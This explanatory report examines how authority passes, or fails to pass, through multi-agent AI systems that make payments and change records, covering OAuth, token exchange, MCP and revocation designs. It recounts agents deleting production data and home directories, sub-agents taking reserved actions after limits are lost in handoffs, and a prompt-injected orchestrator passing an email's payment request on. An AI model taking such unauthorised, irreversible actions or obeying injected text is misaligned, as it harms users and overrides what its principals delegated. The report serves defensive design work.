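# Multi-agent AI systems that handle customer data, payments and code deployments: why permission gaps become serious

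## What these systems are and what they are now allowed to do

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents that pass tasks, data or instructions to one another. Companies have begun to connect these agents to the systems that hold their customer records, make payments and run their software, so one person's typed request can change a record or complete a payment without anyone else being involved. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace every consequential action to a human, keep it within what that person delegated, and let them contest it later. A system has an authorisation gap when an action can go ahead without any check that the person behind the task allowed it.

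### Agents, tools and permissions

An agent is a program in which a language model (software that produces text in response to text) chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reacts to the results. For example, an agent booking a meeting room checks the calendar, finds the room taken and tries another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop of planning, acting and observing. A script that files every invoice in the same folder has no such loop, so it is not an agent.

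A tool is a function that the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as looking up an invoice or sending an email. An agent can do only what its tools allow. In an example from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has given it a Drive tool, or something broader that can do the same job, such as a browser and the login. With different tools, the same language model can therefore draft memos in one department and pay suppliers in another.

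In a multi-agent system, the agents depend on each other's output. For example, one agent might sort the incoming post and another pay the bills it finds there. Reid and colleagues use a slightly broader definition, which includes agents that only write to and read from a shared file. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task and gives each sub-agent a part. An orchestrator preparing a board meeting might give the agenda to one sub-agent and the travel bookings to another.

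The remaining terms come from computer security. A credential is a secret, such as a password or a digital key, that a person or program presents to get into a system. The accounts clerk's login for the company's bank is one example. Authentication establishes who is asking, as when the bank checks the login and recognises the clerk. Authorisation is the decision whether a given action may go ahead, for whom and within what limits. For example, the clerk may pay bills of up to $5,000, and anything larger needs the finance director's approval. Authentication and authorisation are easily confused, and the difference matters for agents because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for the particular request it is making.

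Least privilege is the rule that nobody gets more permission than their job needs. For example, a temp who prints payslips cannot change salaries. Reid and colleagues observe that firms have long limited what each role may do and have kept the person who starts a payment from also approving it. They think firms can extend these practices to agents without reinventing them.

### One refund, four agents

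In an invented example, a customer buys a $180 coffee machine from an online retailer, it arrives broken, and she requests a refund through the retailer's help page. The retailer runs four agents. The intake agent is the orchestrator and the other three are its sub-agents.

1. The intake agent reads her message in the help-desk system and opens a ticket there. It identifies the message as a request for a refund and hands out the work. So far only the help desk has changed.
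2. The records agent reads the customer database, where it finds the order, the price and the reference number of the original card payment. It then changes the status of the order to "refund due".
3. The payment agent takes the amount and the reference number and instructs the retailer's payment provider to return $180 to her card. This changes the retailer's account with the provider, and soon afterwards the customer's account with her own bank.
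4. The notification agent reads her email address from the customer database, sends her a confirmation and closes the ticket. The help desk has changed again, and so has her inbox, from which the retailer cannot fetch the message back.

Of these eight tool uses, three read something and five change something. It matters whose file the records agent opened, and Surapani and colleagues say all eight uses need authorisation, including the reads.

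A customer can ask for a refund, but the permission comes from the retailer. For example, a support manager may have decided that refunds under $200 for broken goods need no further approval. Surapani and colleagues separate the user from the operator because a user may ask for something that the operator forbids. The payment agent has dealt with neither the customer nor the manager. It has a message from another agent and a credential that the payment provider accepts. The provider can authenticate the retailer, but it can't enforce the manager's limit unless somebody has given it that limit. If the limit appears only in the intake agent's instructions, nothing at the payment step will stop a muddled message that asks for $1,800. To enforce the limit there, the system has to pass the permission along with the task, typically in a digital token.

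An analyst at the same retailer might use an assistant to find a cheaper courier. It searches the web, reads price lists and drafts a two-page comparison. It may even consist of several agents, one for each courier. But the analyst sets the task, the assistant works with her access, and she reads the draft before anyone acts on it. Until then, the assistant has changed only a document on her screen. She may overlook a mistake, but a person still has to act on the draft before the mistake can affect a contract. By contrast, nobody reviews the refund before it is issued. The customer learns of it when it is done, and the manager may never look at it.

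Reid and colleagues found both kinds when they consulted people in industry in mid-2026. Firms use agents internally where a person can review the output or a program can test it, as with code. For external work, they tend to use agents with a narrow job and strict limits, because mistakes there damage their reputation and may breach regulations. The refund system belongs to the second kind, and its safety depends on how well the retailer has set those limits.

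### From reading to acting

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey on how firms use AI, which 1,719 people answered between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. "Scaling" is the stage after experimenting and piloting. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The larger organisations were also further ahead with agents that write software, which 31% of their respondents said they were scaling.

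Respondents reported these figures about their own employers, and nobody audited them. Use within any one firm is also narrower than 40% may suggest. Across respondents from organisations of every size, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a news article on the survey. The survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". A firm with a single agent that resets passwords meets that definition, so the 40% does not measure how many firms run multi-agent systems.

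Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, counted the tools in public software repositories that follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from November 2024 for packaging tools so that different agents can use them. Stein found 177,436 tools, up from roughly 4,900 in January 2025, on 19,388 servers, as these packages are called. Stein then used a language model to sort the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65%. On servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

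Several things weaken this as evidence about customer service or payments:

- Only 36% of the published tools act, and about half only read. The shift lies in what developers choose to install.
- Stein had download figures for just 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that someone installed a package, not that an agent ever ran it, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.
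- Private tools inside companies do not appear at all, and a retailer's refund tool would probably be one of them.
- Servers for software development and IT account for 90% of downloads. Those for business management, finance and customer service account for 5%.

Tools that control a web browser or a whole computer drove much of the rise, so the trend mainly concerns programmers and their agents. Payment tools are a small part of it, but they have grown quickly. Stein counted 47 servers with tools that can make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency. These figures also count the tools on offer and do not show how many multi-agent systems use them.

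Stein cites a survey in which 68% of people who build agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervenes. This limit constrains long research or coding jobs, but the refund, at eight steps, would finish before reaching it.

Reid and colleagues name particular deployments, and some of these do act:

| Organisation | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| ServiceNow, which sells workplace software | An orchestrator coordinates several specialised agents across a firm's departments |
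| SiriusXM, a broadcaster | A customer-service agent, Harmony, keeps account history and has authority to give refunds |
| Allianz, an insurer | Claims agents, under the name Nemo, assess, verify and resolve simple claims |
| Walmart | Agents from the supplier Pactum negotiate with suppliers within set limits |
| Telstra, a telecoms company | In a trial, agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to working hardware |
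| Mastercard | Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders can authorise an agent to complete purchases |

These are examples, not a measurement, and only the ServiceNow entry describes an orchestrator with several agents under it. Reid and colleagues say that multi-agent systems designed to coordinate are currently rare. The main exception they found is in coding, where a commercial agent starts several workers on parts of a job. Some customer-facing systems have a router that passes a query to a specialist agent, but usually only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the whole original request. The firms they spoke to had not yet connected agents across different business functions through explicit protocols.

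This finding is slightly at odds with the ServiceNow entry, probably because vendors sell such systems before many customers run them. The sample also seems small, since the report thanks ten people for their advice on industry practice. Still, it is better evidence on this point than the survey or the tool count, because neither covers connections between agents. On this evidence, the four-agent refund is somewhat ahead of common practice, though each of its parts is already on the market.

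### One organisation, shared rules or none

How much a firm can do about its agents depends on who else has agents in the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance, based on the minimum level of shared rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. In the refund example above, the retailer sets the permissions of all four agents and can read all their records. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform sets. The refund would be federated if the payment agent belonged to the payment provider. A contract would then bind both companies, but the retailer could no longer inspect or correct that agent by itself. Open environments have no common authority, and an agent may meet others whose owners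 and aims nobody can vouch for. Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat every such agent as untrusted, however cooperative it seems at first.

A retailer can easily misjudge which tier it is in. If a customer has an AI browser, or a personal agent such as the open-source OpenClaw, write her complaint, the system now includes an agent that the retailer does not control, and the intake agent may be unable to tell. Reid and colleagues would still place the exchange in the federated tier if she has signed in and accepted terms that the retailer can rely on her to keep. If anyone can write to the help page, the exchange belongs in the open tier. In their view, a firm enters a tier by deciding where to deploy its agents, and putting an agent behind a public help page is such a decision, even if the retailer only wanted to answer messages faster.

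## Why the same permission gap costs more when agents can act

The retailer's refund system can act, while the analyst's courier assistant only drafts. The refund system also has four agents, while the assistant may have just one. These differences don't have to occur together. Ten agents may only produce a draft, while a single agent with the right login can empty a bank account.

### Reading or acting, one agent or several

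Wu, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (2026) that a person can reject a model's wrong text, but a wrong action may take effect before anyone notices.

Adding agents also adds handoffs, where one agent passes a task or data to another, and a fact or a limit can change at each handoff. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured how a false statement spread through groups of agents and found that agents in a chain adopted it one after another.

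Failures of each kind have been reported. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which language models summarising meetings of several people disclosed private information about 40% of the time, even when the prompt contained explicit privacy instructions. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) recounts a reported incident in which a coding agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment and ended up deleting production data, the data that a live service runs on, along with the backups, in a single request. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish says that OpenAI's model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested, in which a sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete folder path and started deleting files from his home directory.

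| | Agents can only read and draft | Agents can act |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | A meeting summary discloses private information, and a person can still delete the line (tests cited by Reid and colleagues) | A coding agent deletes production data and the backups (incident recounted by Rahman and colleagues) |
| **Several agents** | Each agent in a chain adopts the same false statement, and the reader receives a wrong report (tests in *From Spark to Fire*) | A sub-agent receives a wrong path and deletes a user's files (user's account in eWeek) |

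The left column lists test results, and the right column lists losses that people reported. This difference is partly an effect of reporting, since people rarely post about a bad draft they threw away. But it also fits Wu and colleagues' argument, because a person still has to act on a draft before it can cause damage.

### What makes a wrong action expensive

Reid and colleagues treat risk in the usual way, as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and conclude that a firm may accept a higher failure rate where the harm would be minor. The severity of a wrong action depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, how fast the agent works and how long it takes someone to notice. The number of handoffs mainly affects the likelihood of harm.

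Kudish recovered his files from backups, but in the incident that Rahman and colleagues recount, the backups were lost too. The two agents did much the same thing, and the difference in loss depended on whether the backups survived.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's coding agent and public API. According to a summary by Cosmic, a software vendor, only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. But about half of the tool calls concerned software engineering, and only 4% concerned finance and accounting.

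*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain steps for their own approval. In one, the agents may check and prepare supplier payments but not issue them. Xu and colleagues classed 99% of the reserved actions as irreversible. They chose these actions for their consequences, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents take them, but it does suggest that the rare irreversible actions are mostly the ones that need authorisation.

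The number of people a mistake can affect depends on the agent's reach, meaning everything it could do with its permissions if it made a mistake or somebody took it over. A refund agent that can access only one order can harm one customer, but one with write access to the whole customer database can harm every customer. Copies increase the potential harm because, as Reid and colleagues note, agents that a firm starts from one specification all share its flaws.

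The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do before someone notices a fault. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day, spread evenly, makes about 42 an hour. If a faulty rule affects every payment, someone who notices within the hour has 42 wrong payments to deal with, compared with 1,000 if they notice the next morning. Agents may also continue after people point out the error. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, the AI Village, in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The main loss was more than eight hours of each agent's time. If the list had named customers due a refund, and the agents had been able to pay them, four days of the same mistake would have cost a lot of money.

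As for handoffs, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents office requests with an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. An upstream agent had already spotted the problem. Sun and colleagues then varied the note that reached the agent in charge of the action:

- When the note carried the condition over directly, the condition always survived and the agent never took the forbidden action.
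- A light summary weakened the condition in 25% of cases, but the agent still took no forbidden action.
- An ordinary handoff note weakened it every time, and the agent took the forbidden action in 54% of cases.

The test was harsher than conditions in a well-built system, because the agent was told to treat the note as authoritative and couldn't look up the original policy. Still, with the light summary, a firm that monitored only final actions would have seen a perfect record while a quarter of its handoffs lost the limit.

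### A worked estimate

These factors fit into one line:

**expected loss = actions × probability of an unauthorised action × mean loss × share not recovered**

In this invented example, a company's agents make 1,000 payments a day, averaging 400 euros each, and the company recovers half of what it wrongly pays out. At each handoff, a payment has a 0.1% chance of losing its authorised scope, meaning the limits set by the person behind the task. For simplicity, every payment that loses its scope goes to the wrong place in full.

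With one handoff, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × 400 × 0.5, or 200 euros a day. With three handoffs, the chance that at least one loses the scope is 1 − 0.999³, or just under 0.3%, and the expected loss is about 600 euros a day.

If the agents only draft the payments, and a clerk who checks them misses one error in ten, the expected loss falls to 20 euros a day with one handoff and 60 with three. Two extra handoffs therefore add 40 euros a day where a person checks and 400 where nobody does. The ability to act and the number of handoffs are separate causes of loss, but their effects multiply, so a careless handoff does the most damage in a system that can make payments. However, checking 1,000 drafts at 30 seconds each takes the clerk more than eight hours, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a stream of approval requests begin to approve by reflex.

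The average loss is a poor guide to the worst day, which depends on how much the payment agent can spend. The agent pays out 400,000 euros on a normal day, so the company has to set any daily limit above that, perhaps at 500,000. If a thief took over the agent and spent up to the limit, and the company again recovered half, it would lose 250,000 euros, or 1,250 days of average losses at one handoff. The company would probably recover less than half, since a thief has every reason to move the money on. But if a 250,000 euro loss happened once in ten years, it would add only about 70 euros to the average daily loss. A company that looks only at the expected loss would hardly notice the difference between a tight limit and a loose one.

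### When agents share their mistakes

The step from 200 to 600 euros assumes that the handoffs fail independently, but agents that run on the same language model probably don't. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, in which, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

If every agent makes mistakes on the same difficult payments, they lose the scope hardly more often over three handoffs than over one, and the expected loss stays near 200 euros. So 600 euros is close to the top of the range. But shared mistakes also make checking less effective, because companies often add an agent to check the others, and a checker that makes the same mistakes will approve the same bad payments.

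The estimate also assumes that payments go wrong independently. If a shared flaw instead made every payment go wrong on one day in a thousand and had no effect on other days, the expected loss would still be 200 euros a day, but the company would typically lose nothing for years and then 200,000 euros in a day.

Experiments support the worry that agents can fail together from a shared cause. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) put factual errors into six multi-agent workflows that answered questions. An error in the input that all the agents shared cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with roughly 2 to 4 points for an error in one agent's input. Rahman and colleagues found something similar in a simulated finance system of seven specialist agents, where a transfer must pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks. Their attacks succeeded most often when they corrupted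 the information that all the specialists read, so four checks add little protection over one if they all rely on the same false record.

The constant 0.1% per handoff is also a simplification. Xu and colleagues tested hierarchies in which supervisors divide up the work and agents at the bottom use the tools. More than 70% of the lost limits were lost at the first handoff, whether the hierarchy had one level of supervisors or three. Yet unauthorised actions rose from 2.7% of tasks with one level to 19.8% with three. They attribute this mostly to the extra levels adding more agents that are equipped to act after a limit has been lost.

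The probability in the formula therefore covers two events, the system losing the limit and an agent then exceeding it. The model at the end of the chain can greatly affect the likelihood of the second. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's limit in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs, the highest rate among the models Xu and colleagues tested, but hierarchies made up entirely of Sol agents overstepped in only 1% of tasks. When Sol supervised agents running on GPT-5.4 Nano, a combination companies have an obvious reason to choose because Nano is cheaper, 24.9% of tasks included an unauthorised action.

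These percentages cannot be used directly in the payment estimate because Xu and colleagues made a forbidden action available in every task, and most real payments present no such opportunity. Their deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool use, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth.

### Private data in a read-only assistant

An assistant that cannot change anything can still do serious harm if it holds private data and can send it out, which is one objection to the two-by-two table. In a hypothetical example from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, an agent with permission to read a firm's quarterly revenue passes the figures to a charting agent, which calls an outside service to draw the chart. The figures have then left the firm, although no agent altered a record.

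The objection is right about the harm, but such an assistant is not really read-only. Stein classes sending an email as an action, alongside editing a file, and a call that sends revenue figures to another company has the same effect as an email. A charting tool does not look like an action tool, so a firm may well classify it as analysis. The left column of the table should therefore include only systems whose output goes to a person entitled to see everything the agents can read. The meeting summary belongs there while it sits in the organiser's drafts, but it moves to the right column once the system emails it to everyone who attended.

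The formula also works poorly for disclosure. Nobody can take back information that a stranger has read, so the share not recovered is 100%, and there are no invoices to calculate the mean loss from.

### One agent with full access

A stronger objection is that many of the best-known destructive incidents involved a single agent. In 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database. The case that Rahman and colleagues recount also involved one coding agent. eWeek reports that the model cleared the production database of another GPT-5.6 Sol user, Bruno Lemos, after running destructive tests by mistake, and mentions no sub-agent.

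Even where a sub-agent did the damage, it is not clear that the handoff caused it. *Incident 1671* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records a July 2026 report by the investor Matt Shumer that a cleanup task had deleted most of the files in his home directory before he stopped it. A review sub-agent had reportedly got the directory's location wrong and run a command to delete it. Xu and colleagues present this as a case in which authority was not preserved through delegation. But Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that doesn't depend on delegation. Sottiaux said the deletions happened most commonly when users had switched on full access and were running the agent without a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a program can change) or automatic review. The model then, he said, tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and deleted the real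 one.

A single agent with the same access could make that mistake. The handoff played a clearer role in Kudish's case, because the sub-agent started from a path it had received, but this rests on his own account.

Some evidence suggests that splitting up the work helps in coding. *BOAD* (2025) reports a manual comparison of runs in which a single agent and a multi-agent system got different results on the same software bug. The single agents frequently made very long changes that went beyond the bug, while the multi-agent system tended to make short, local ones. In a minority of cases, the multi-agent system relied on a sub-agent's unvalidated output and failed where the single agent succeeded. But a company can't test a payment before making it, the way programmers can test code before using it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists it as an open question when interaction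 between agents amplifies errors and when it dampens them.

### What several agents add

The best evidence that using several agents can itself create a problem comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared three arrangements with the same tasks, tools and models and no attacker. Single agents took reserved actions in 0.4% of tasks. Peer networks, where agents of equal rank pass work to one another, did so in 0.7%, and the rate barely changed between two agents and eight. Hierarchies did so in 11.7%.

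The number of agents therefore matters less than whether the agent with the tools receives the original request or a restatement of it. Hierarchies also completed 97.1% of the tasks, compared with 86.1% for peer networks, so a company has a good reason to choose them despite the risk.

Several agents can also break a limit that none of them breaks individually. Wu and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks for an economy flight the next morning for under $250. A planning agent picks a morning flight and a ranking agent chooses an economy ticket at $235. The booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, checks that the payment went through, and charges her $263. Each step looks fine, but none compares the final total with the original request. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves more generally that two agents can each be safe on every input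 and still form an unsafe system when they exchange messages. The proof does not show how often this happens.

Connections between agents also let a problem in one agent spread to others. When Rahman and colleagues tampered with one specialist in their simulated finance system, they measured the ratio of the disturbance across the whole run to the disturbance at that specialist. The ratio was highest when they had compromised only one agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an outsider who planted a link to an editable set of rules in one agent's memory. That agent then passed the link to a second agent unprompted, which extended the outsider's influence to both. The same paper points out that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's.

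However, using several agents does not give the system any power that its owner hasn't granted, and it may let the owner grant less. In another of O'Reilly's examples, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make the transfer, so only the banking agent needs access to the bank. If the retailer arranges its refund system the same way, a mistake by the notification agent cannot move money on its own. The payment agent can still pay out everything its credential allows, as a single agent with that credential could, but it now depends on other agents to tell it what the manager permitted.

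## How authority passes from a person through several agents

The payment agent in the refund system takes instructions from other agents, so the manager's limit reaches it only if each of them passes the limit on. Surapani and colleagues describe this route as a hierarchy of five principals, meaning people or programs whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. The five are the human user, the operator (the company that configures the agents and sets the rules), the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tool that carries out the action.

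In one example, a user asks an orchestrator to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. A booking sub-agent finds a seat for $847 and charges the user's stored card. The user's permission therefore has to pass to the orchestrator, then the sub-agent, then the payment tool.

### From the sign-in to the tool

The user signs in first. An identity provider, such as her company's login service, checks her password and confirms her identity to the travel system. OpenID Connect, a common standard for this, covers only authentication, so her sign-in does not yet let anyone charge her card.

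She then gives the orchestrator access. Under OAuth, the standard behind many "Allow this app?" screens, an authorisation server obtains her consent and issues an access token, a string of characters that the orchestrator presents with each request. The token has a scope (the kinds of action it allows), an audience (the service that should accept it) and an expiry time. Scopes tend to be broad. Surapani and colleagues mention the scope "email.send", which lets an agent send email without limiting the recipient, content or purpose. A scope for card payments would cover the Tokyo flight and anything else she could buy.

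The orchestrator can hand the booking to the sub-agent in several ways, and the choice decides what the payment tool can find out:

| What the orchestrator hands over | Can the tool see the person? | Can the tool see which agent is calling? | What the sub-agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of its own token | Yes | No, the call seems to come from the orchestrator | Everything the user let the orchestrator do |
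| Only the instruction, so the sub-agent uses its own login | No | Yes | Everything its own login allows |
| A new token, which the authorisation server issues in exchange for the old one | Yes | Yes, and the orchestrator before it | Whatever the new token allows |

Finally, the sub-agent calls the payment tool. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), compares the authorisation server, which issues tokens, to a passport office and the tool's server to a bouncer. The tool's server checks that the token is valid, that it is for this service, that its scope covers the call and that the server's own policy allows the call. A wrong payment can pass all of these checks, because a token that allows "payments" contains nothing that links the charge to a flight to Tokyo.

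Copying the orchestrator's token to the sub-agent is easy, but it gives up the most control. The sub-agent can then do far more than book one flight, the tool cannot identify which agent is calling, and nobody can cancel the sub-agent's token without cancelling the orchestrator's. O'Reilly describes a bank where a planning agent is allowed to read liquidity projections to write a daily summary, and delegates the charts to one agent and the text to another. Unless something narrows the permissions on the way, the chart agent may receive account-level data it does not need, so access grows without a break-in or anyone's approval.

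The new token in the table's last row comes from token exchange, an OAuth extension published as RFC 8693 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols. *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy*, an explanation from the AI software company DataRobot, describes the token's two key fields. The "sub" field identifies the person who started the task and stays the same throughout. The "act" field identifies the party making the current call, and each handoff adds an entry that contains the previous one. The payment tool's token would list the user, the booking sub-agent acting for her, and the orchestrator that handed the sub-agent the task.

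A developer can skip token exchange and have each agent request a fresh token in its own name. The "sub" field then names the agent instead of the user, so the user is missing from the record and the tool applies the agent's permissions rather than the user's. Token exchange avoids this, but recording the chain of agents does not narrow their permissions, so an exchanged token can name every agent and still allow every payment.

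### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own wider permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define it with a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of a party and a resource that the party may access. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

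**(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R**

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show her everyone's salaries. She isn't allowed to open the HR database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the database checks only the agent's permissions, she gets the salaries. The agent should act with her permissions instead of its own.

Surapani and colleagues trace a less obvious case, in which a read-only task ends in a payment:

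1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains a request for a payment, and takes it for an instruction. (This is prompt injection, which the next section explains.)
3. It passes the request to a finance sub-agent and leaves out the read-only limit.
4. The finance sub-agent presents a valid credential to the payment tool.
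5. The tool recognises the credential and pays. It cannot tell that the request came from an email and not from the user.

The definition from Siu and colleagues doesn't quite fit this case. The user may be an accountant who is authorized to pay invoices, so the pair (user, payments) may well be in R. Siu and colleagues would class the attack as prompt injection, while Surapani and colleagues treat it as a confused deputy because the outsider who wrote the email has no right to make the payment. The difference matters because a tool that checks the user's own permissions will refuse the salary request but will pay the invoice if the user is an accountant. To refuse the invoice, the tool has to check what she delegated, which was only the reading.

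This mistake is easier to make when several agents are involved. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that lacks a permission can ask one that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. They think language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They therefore recommend checking authorisation again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry.

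### Narrowing authority at each step

Attenuation narrows the authority at each handoff, so that

**authority of the sub-agent ⊆ authority of the orchestrator ⊆ what the user granted**

The user in the Tokyo example authorized one flight, on one day, for up to $1,500. Once the orchestrator has chosen a seat, it could give the booking sub-agent a token for a single charge of $847 to the airline. Someone who took over the sub-agent could make only that charge.

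Some token formats enforce this by design. Anyone holding a macaroon, a type of token from 2014, can add restrictions such as a time limit or a recipient, but cannot remove any. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes a similar chain of tokens for agents. Each agent signs the grant it passes on. The verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking each one's signature, whether it stays within the limits of the grant it came from, and whether it has been revoked. It never relies on the result of an earlier check. Separate rules determine which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many steps delegation can go.

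Under attenuation, authority can only shrink as it passes from agent to agent, so the orchestrator has to start with at least every permission its sub-agents will need. O'Reilly's payment chain avoids this because only the banking agent can access the bank. But the banking agent then acts with its own wider permissions, and it becomes a confused deputy if it doesn't check the requester's. A system could also let the orchestrator pass on a permission that it cannot use itself. This limits what the orchestrator can do directly, but not what it can authorize other agents to do.

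An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Binding the token to its holder requires the caller to also prove that it has a particular secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Binding helps only against theft because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, proof that the caller holds the key does not show that the agent chose the tool for an authorised purpose.

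Short token lifetimes also limit the damage. The payment agent in the previous section's estimate made about 42 payments an hour. If someone steals its token and the tool checks only the expiry time, the thief could, at that rate, make up to about 42 more payments with a one-hour token, but only three or four with a five-minute token. Because expiry depends on time rather than on the task, though, a token may still work after the task has finished, or expire halfway through. Surapani and colleagues add that a call that was fine as a task's first step may no longer be fine as its fiftieth. Asking for approval more often doesn't easily solve this, because people go back to approving by reflex.

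According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP clarifies how an agent can ask for more permission during a task (step-up authorisation) and how it can request refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens without another sign-in. An agent can therefore start with few permissions and ask for more when it needs them, which is better than starting with all of them. However, it should keep the scopes it requested earlier, so its authority grows over a long task unless something else removes the old permissions.

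### Taking authority back during a task

If the user cancels the Tokyo booking while the sub-agent is still working, the system has to stop a payment that may already be queued. Reid and colleagues say a change of permission has to interrupt the agents, because a check at the start of the task will miss it. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to revoke authority during a task in the work they reviewed, but several 2026 papers propose one.

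In *DelegateGuard* (2026), revoking a grant also revokes every grant that descends from it. This matters because many agent frameworks queue work, so a worker may start its part after someone has cancelled the orchestrator's task. With this rule, the tool refuses the worker's call even if nobody has revoked the worker's own token.

The rule is too simple when an agent holds authority from more than one source, a problem that *VERA* (2026) addresses. Suppose the sales manager and the support manager have each allowed an agent to read the customer database. If the sales manager withdraws her permission, the agent should keep working for support. If both withdraw at once, it has to stop, even though neither withdrawal would have stopped it alone. The system therefore has to work out the combined effect of the withdrawals, even when the managers work for different companies.

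*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) focuses on work that is already under way. Even after a system decides who keeps their authority, a request sent before that decision might still take effect. The proposed protocol certifies that no known token or transfer in progress can use the withdrawn authority for a later protected action.

Even a good revocation protocol may act too late to stop some payments, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes a procedure for dealing with the consequences. The system stops new work, cancels or contains actions in progress depending on their side effects, and reports any agents it could not reach. The audit record then lists how long the revocation took to spread, which actions had already gone through, and what exposure remains. If the revocation took longer than the system's declared limit, people take over and handle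 it as an incident.

### What OAuth, MCP and A2A cover

OAuth already has many of the parts needed to pass authority through several agents. Token exchange can record a chain of delegation, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details such as an amount. But according to Surapani and colleagues, the parties need a shared vocabulary for those details, and no standard turns "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo" into limits that an airline's payment system can read.

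MCP builds on OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. But the current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional. Servers that support it should follow the specification's rules if agents reach them over the web, but should not if they exchange data directly with an agent on the same machine. The rules also cover only the step between an agent and a tool server, so they neither narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next nor record the chain between them.

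Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol for communication between agents. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which lists what it can do and which kinds of sign-in it accepts. O'Reilly objects that this helps agents find and contact one another but does not show whether a person's instruction justifies a particular action further down the chain.

Surapani and colleagues compared three arrangements against their own requirements. In an MCP setup within one company, nothing narrows authority between agents. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, every call passes through the cloud provider's permission checks, but one agent calls another under the permissions of its assigned role, not under a reduced version of what the user delegated. They found that a workflow crossing two companies over A2A covered none of the requirements. They built this last case from the protocols' capabilities, so it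 shows what the protocols leave out, not how an actual deployment performs.

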